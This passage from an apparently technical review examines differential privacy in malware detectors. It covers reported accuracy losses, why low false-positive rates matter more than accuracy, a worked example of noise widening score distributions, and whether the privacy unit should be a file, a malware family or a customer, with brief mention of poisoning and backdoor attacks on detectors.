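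They say the private model led at ε = 20 because the noise prevented overfitting. But the test set had only 500 apps, so a lead of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. Their printed algorithm also clips the average gradient instead of each app's gradient, which would make the stated ε too low.

Federated Android malware detectors add little evidence on DP. In *Assessing the Effect of Model Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning*, Nawshin, Arnal and colleagues (2024) review five earlier detectors and describe none as using DP. *Federated Learning for Cybersecurity A Privacy-Preserving Approach* (2025) combines clipping, DP and encrypted aggregation in a system for intrusion detection and malware classification.

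No malware result published in 2025 or 2026 appears to give both ε and the resulting loss. The closest result is for a related task, finding security flaws in Android code. *Assuring Privacy of AI-Powered Community Driven Android Code Vulnerability Detection* (Piras, 2025) reports that accuracy was unchanged at 96% with ε between 1 and 1.5.

### Why false alarms matter more than accuracy

Vendors run detectors at very low false-positive rates because almost all the files they scan are harmless. If a detector scans a million harmless files a day, raising the rate from 0.1% to 0.5% increases false alarms from 1,000 to 5,000 a day. On a test set that is half malware, the same change lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

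A detector can be weak despite a very good overall score. The ordinary decision-tree model in *EMBER2024* (2025) scores 0.9949 out of 1 on a standard measure that covers all alarm thresholds. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 false alarms a day in this example, it misses 5.5% of malware.

Privacy noise is likely to do most harm at low false-positive rates. Suppose that harmless files have scores spread around 0 in a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and malicious files have the same spread around 5. Noise in the model's weights shifts each file's score by a different amount. Suppose this widens both curves by 20%:

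| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on balanced data, threshold at 2.5 | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| False-positive rate, threshold at 3.09 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Malware detected, threshold reset for 0.1% false positives | 97.2% | 85.9% |

Differential privacy lowers accuracy by just over one percentage point, but the vendor must accept either five times as many false alarms or an 11-point drop in detection. The vendor can reset the threshold without using any privacy budget if it has enough public harmless files.

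None of the three studies gives a detection rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Gondara and colleagues report accuracy on the balanced version of EMBER, in which half the files are harmless. If a 3-percentage-point loss in accuracy came entirely from false alarms, it would mean 60,000 more false alarms per million harmless files. Amjath and Henna plot detection against false positives, but their test set has only about 100 harmless apps, so a single false alarm adds about 1 percentage point to the false-positive rate.

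Nawshin and colleagues report false-positive rates for their model, which sorts malware into types by behaviour. At ε = 0.2, the share of other malware that the model wrongly labelled as SMS malware rose from 0.7% to 6%. These errors confuse types of malware and are not false alarms on harmless apps, but they show how unevenly noise can affect a detector. In *Differential Privacy for Security Telemetry*, Homayoun (2026) similarly found that adding noise to the features made some rare network attacks undetectable.

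### One file, one family or one customer

A guarantee for each file gives every file the same protection, but much malware is already public. SOREL-20M alone includes 10 million disarmed malicious files. The sensitive records are more often harmless, such as a program a company wrote for its own use. Massidda and colleagues point out that even a list of installed apps can reveal personal habits.

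A developer could therefore exclude known public malware from the privacy guarantee and train on it without noise. That would improve accuracy but remove the limit on how much an attacker's files in the public collection could influence the model. Clipping the gradients of all the public files would keep part of that protection.

Near-copies cause a different problem. If a company submits 100 successive versions of an in-house program, ε = 1 for each file gives a worthless guarantee for the group. The fixed ε that Gondara and colleagues report has the same weakness. It relies on the files being independent, but versions of one program can appear in many two-week batches and so influence all five models.

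Choosing the customer as the unit would cover all the versions one company submits, but it would also reduce n in the noise formula from the number of files to the number of customers. If the 599,718 EMBER files came from 3,000 customers, the noise on a linear model at ε = 1 would rise from 0.04% of the largest possible signal to about 8%.

Files in a malware family are also near-copies, because malware writers release many variants to avoid detection. If the privacy unit were a whole family instead of one file, hundreds of planted variants would have no more influence than one file has now. But the same limit would apply to what the detector learns from a genuine family with thousands of samples. Limiting each family's influence would also do little against the backdoor of Severi and colleagues, since an attacker can plant harmless programs that share only the trigger. A limit on each submitter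 would cover those files, unless the attacker opened more accounts.

No published study appears to have measured the accuracy of a differentially private malware detector when the unit of privacy is a customer, a device or a malware family.
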